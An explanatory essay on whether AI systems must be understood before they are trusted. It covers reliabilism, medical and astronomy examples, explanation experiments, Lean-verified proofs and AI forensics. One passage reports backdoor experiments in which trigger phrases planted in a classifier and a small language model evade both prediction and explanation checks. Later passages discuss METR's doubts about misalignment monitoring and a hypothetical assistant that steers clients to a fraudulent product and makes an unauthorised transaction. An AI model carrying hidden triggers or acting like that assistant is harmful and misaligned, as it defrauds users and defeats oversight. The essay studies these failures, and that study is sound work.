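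Readable neurons don't make a whole network readable, however. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed grew with model size. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 needed about 14,000 for each word or piece of a word, and the largest needed about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many contributions by reading descriptions one at a time, so researchers would still have to find larger units, as engineers do when they group transistors into adders.

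Reactions to Cammarata's essay have been mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped devise the three-number example, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, which also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that one original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate new and unexpected behaviour. A description that predicts when a neuron responds to ordinary text may not predict what the network will do with an untried kind of prompt. The microprocessor example also suggests that knowing how each part works may not be enough to understand the whole. Each of its transistors is a simple switch, and Jonas and Kording knew exactly how every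 one worked.

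## Must we understand a system before trusting it?

Researchers can't yet explain how a large neural network reaches most of its answers, so people who rely on one need some other reason to trust it. Some philosophers think evidence of reliability is enough, as it is for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. Their critics point to cases in which people wrongly trusted a system because of its good record. They also argue that anyone affected by a decision deserves to know the reasons for it.

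### The case for reliability without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors don't fully understand. Critics of medical AI complained that learned systems find associations instead of causes, contain no theory of disease and cannot be inspected. London replied that the same is true of much of what doctors do. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also often gone wrong by relying on theories. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had some reason to expect each one to work. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy,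 tested accuracy matters more than an explanation.

Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* describes a trial that applied this standard to AI. Researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women having mammograms to two groups. In one group, two people read each scan, and in the other, a person working with an AI system read it. The first results, published in 2023, showed that cancer detection rates were similar in both groups and that staff had much less work in the AI group. Nobody had to know how the system recognised a tumour. Those results did not cover longer-term effects on the women's health, which the researchers planned to measure later.

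Juan Durán and co-authors have developed a general theory of this kind, called computational reliabilism. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. We have similar grounds for trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what to look for, and other scientists can dispute their findings. For an algorithm, Durán would look at its technical performance, the scientific knowledge its designers built into it, and how well it has stood up to testing and criticism by others.

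High accuracy is therefore not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Durán still considers it unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network represented either.

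This broad notion of reliability makes the theory more plausible but weakens the contrast between reliability and understanding, because someone who asks how programmers wrote the code, or which scientific concepts they put into it, is already learning about the inside of the system.

### What a good record leaves out

A system's track record reflects the conditions in which it has been used. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement.

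Knowing what a system relies on can show which changes to worry about. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common. Doctors who know the program relies on them can expect it to become less accurate. If they knew only its past accuracy, they would find out after it had missed cases.

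Ratti and Zuchowski take their remedy from London's own work on drugs. A trial shows only that a molecule works at certain doses, on a certain schedule, in certain patients. An AI system should likewise come with a description of the data, equipment, users and purposes for which developers tested it. A hospital could then see whether its scanners come from a different manufacturer from those used in testing, though someone would still have to judge whether the difference matters.

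Developers may also update a system after its record was compiled. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that even for a single version, reliability doesn't settle whom to believe when a doctor and a program disagree, because which of them is more reliable depends on which cases are counted. Suppose that a program diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 85%, but that among patients with a rare form of the disease the program is right half the time and the doctor 80%. Deferring to the more reliable one then means trusting the program for patients in general but the doctor for a patient who may have the rare form.

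A different problem, raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that one error can be serious enough that people should stop trusting a system even though its success rate has hardly changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The software stored the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, on which the value exceeded that limit and the calculation failed.

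Durán replies that a serious error should count against a system if it is systematic. One way to check is to run the system again under similar conditions. An error that never recurs may have been bad luck, but a recurring one shows that some of the evidence for the system's reliability was inadequate, wrong or missing, and people should find out which. Durán notes that formal verification of the software would have caught the Ariane fault. That seems right, but formal verification means analysing the program itself. Someone had to know about the 16-bit number to catch the fault, though they didn't need to understand the rocket completely.

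People can also be owed reasons for a decision, however reliable the system that made it. Durán mentions a patient who was wrongly flagged as a drug user by NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. The program had counted prescriptions for the patient's pets, which were listed under the owner's name. Even a 99% accuracy rate would not have helped this patient contest the result. To correct the error, someone had to know which records the program used, though not how it weighed them. US law similarly entitles people refused a loan to a statement of the specific reasons. Defenders of computational reliabilism accept that a doctor needs more than a trustworthy result to justify acting on it.

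Some of them also make correction part of the theory. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts practices that let people contest, audit and correct a system as evidence of its reliability. Few patients or doctors could assess all this evidence themselves. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) conclude that institutions have to divide this work.

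London called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that this gives designers a reason to build them. A very accurate system does patients no good if doctors ignore it or misread its output. A trial can measure how often that happens if it records patient outcomes as well as the program's accuracy.

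### Weak evidence or a closed box?

In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that a lack of evidence linking a model to the world is the main limit on how much people can understand through it. People may therefore be blaming opacity for a problem caused by missing evidence.

One of Sullivan's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Simulated people live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces sharply divided neighbourhoods. A programmer could write this model in many ways, and a reader can learn from it without seeing the code. To explain segregation in a real city, though, researchers need evidence that people there move for this reason.

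The same applies to neural networks. Researchers already have a great deal of evidence connecting a mole's appearance with skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to what doctors understand, even if it is opaque. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs has no such support. It might be responding to grooming or pose, and a full list of its weights would not show whether facial structure played any part in its guesses. The network said to recognise criminals has the same weakness.

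Opening a model can still help someone notice that the evidence is weak, as reading the pneumonia model did with its asthma rule.

Astronomers who make images of black holes face both problems. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but together they collect only a small part of the information that an Earth-sized telescope would. Many different images fit the same data, so imaging programs have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. The analysis is also slow. The image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 released in 2019 used data from 2017, and an image released in 2025 used data from 2021. Observations now take about a week a year but may eventually continue year-round, so astronomers are interested in faster methods based on machine learning.

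Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can trust an opaque imaging method when other methods provide independent checks on its results. They see little need to make the method explainable then. They are more worried about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, whose appearance changes quickly. Astronomers interpret it using simulations of hot gas in strong gravity, without fully understanding why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on the simulations would reproduce their errors, and making the network transparent would not remove them.

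Independent checks must not share the same sources of error. Two imaging programs that rest on the same mistaken assumption may produce the same wrong result, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

### Can checks on predictions ever be enough?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, claim to prove that no check on a model's predictions can certify that it is trustworthy. Their proof compares two programs. Both add up the same weighted features to reach a decision, but the second also adds 8v, where v is a feature that is zero in every test case. The two programs therefore give identical outputs in testing, and every score computed from those outputs, including accuracy and confidence, is identical too. Anyone who could read the weights would see the 8 immediately. If v becomes 1 in use, the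 second program's total rises by 8 and many of its answers change. In a simulation, its accuracy fell from 82% to 41%.

The theorem assumes that the checks use only cases drawn from the test conditions, and that v varies in use but not in those conditions. A second theorem allows v to vary a little during testing, in which case the two programs' scores differ a little. The proof shows that such a pair of programs can exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that real models usually contain a feature like v. The proof resembles Moore's substitute machine in this respect.

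Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure before release without access to its structure, which would rule out certifying a model that a company offers only online. Their conclusion is broader than the theorem supports. A customer who suspects v can make up a case with v = 1, submit it and see whether the answer changes. The theorem doesn't cover this because a made-up case does not come from the test conditions. It distinguishes passive records from interventions, as in the thermostat example, and an outsider can intervene. Trying a dozen features this way takes minutes, but if the trigger is one particular long phrase, there are too many possible phrases to try.

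The experiments also show that looking at a model's structure may not be enough. In one, the researchers planted a rare cue in the training messages for a simple text classifier. By the end, adding the cue to a message fooled the classifier 88% of the time, compared with 28% without the attack, while its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. A measure of how far its feature weights had shifted rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below 0.20, the limit for passing that the paper uses elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers planted a trigger phrase in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The attack worked 99% of the time when 20% of the training examples in one class contained the phrase. The check on predictions did not detect the attack. The check on explanations also missed it, because the researchers computed the explanations on texts that did not contain the phrase.

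### Do explanations help people decide?

People can trust a system too much or too little. Their trust is called calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Haritz, Krone and Liebig argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) that calibrated trust requires a reasonably accurate idea of when the system succeeds and when it fails. Experiments suggest that explanations, which ought to help people form that idea, often make them more trusting whether or not the system is right.

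In an experiment with 308 people, published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues varied the answers that a language model gave to factual questions. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, even when those answers were wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

Experts have this problem too. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a standard AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, with or without a picture highlighting the areas of the X-ray that influenced the model.

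| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the explanations, clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they had lost, a difference small enough to be chance, even though the pictures should have revealed the model's bias. When the model predicted pneumonia because a patient was over 80, for example, the picture could highlight signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

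Showing people the whole model can even make them worse at noticing mistakes. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when it was right. People who could see the formula were also worse at correcting it when it badly overpriced an unusual flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them.

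Explanations do help when they make an answer easier to check. Across five studies, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In hard mazes, an easy-to-follow explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, because checking the suggestion took less effort than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer without it. This fits the result with sources. People can look up a source, but they have to work out for themselves what a highlighted patch of an X-ray means.

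### Checking the answer instead of the system

When an answer is easy to check, nobody has to trust whatever produced it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, whether the program searched systematically, guessed or contained a hidden fault.

Mathematicians can now trust proofs that are far too long to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified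 it as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms or results already proved. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra axiom. They also have to trust the checking program, but it is far smaller than Claude, and people understand it. They don't need to know how Claude found the argument, whether it could do so again, or even whether it is generally honest.

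Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), whose signatories included Terence Tao, accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This is compatible with trusting a checked proof, which establishes that a theorem is true and lets other mathematicians safely build on it. Those who want to know why the theorem is true, or which of the proof's ideas would help with another problem, may still have most of their work to do after the proof is verified.

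Most of what people ask of AI can't be checked like this. A doctor can't verify a prognosis before choosing a treatment, and a government may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. The claim that a model won't do something catastrophic in a situation nobody has tried is even harder to check. A long record without a failure can't establish very high reliability either, because nobody can run enough tests.

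We might also trust a system because it isn't capable of doing much harm. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The independent evaluator METR assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and if they wouldn't, not detecting one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

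Limited capability is a good reason to trust a system, and it requires no knowledge of how the system works. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, so developers will need another.

### What investigators need after a failure

After something goes wrong, people want to know the cause, and a success rate doesn't show it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary case in which a financial firm uses an AI assistant, built on another company's language model, to look up documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampered training data, a planted false document, instructions hidden in a message, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions.

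Three parties investigate. "Grey-box" here means access to the records of a system's use but not to the model's weights. Engineers use the term differently, to mean a partly known equation.

| | White-box: the model's provider | Grey-box: the financial firm | Black-box: an outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to collect | Weights, earlier saved versions, training data and logs | Prompts, stored documents, conversation logs, records of the assistant's actions | Answers, their timing and other visible behaviour |
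| How to preserve it | Signed copies of weights and data, with a record of their origin | Snapshots of documents, logs and settings before they change | Transcripts with times and the stated model version |
| What to test | Whether particular training data led to the behaviour; what changed between versions | Whether a document or message changed the answers; replays of the parts the firm controls | Responses to similar requests, or an imitation model built from them |
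| Likely finding | A detailed account of the cause | A probable cause | A tentative conclusion |

In practice, access is usually less complete than this. The party with the weights may not have the relevant evidence. If a false document in the firm's files caused the problem, there could be nothing wrong with the weights, and the provider might search them for months without finding the cause. Tools for reading a model's internals also often fail to identify behaviour that researchers planted on purpose, so white-box access provides a detailed account only at best.

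Some of the evidence disappears quickly. A model's activations last only while it is computing, and firms rarely save the full input the model had when it answered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. The provider may also have updated the model without announcing it, in which case the regulator would be testing a different system from the one that cost clients their money. There is no standard way to prove which version gave a particular answer.

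Even the right version may not repeat its mistake, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the assistant recommended the fraudulent product in 2% of similar conversations, there would be about a 13% chance that it never did so in 100 replays. An investigator who found no problem in ten replays would have learned very little.

The firm can often find the cause without understanding the model, provided it kept the right records. It can replay the same conversations many times with and without the suspect document and see whether removing it stops the recommendations. This requires the document as it was at the time, the full text that went into the model, and continued access to the version of the model that was running. The firm has to arrange all of these before anything goes wrong, and it needs the provider's help to keep access to that version.
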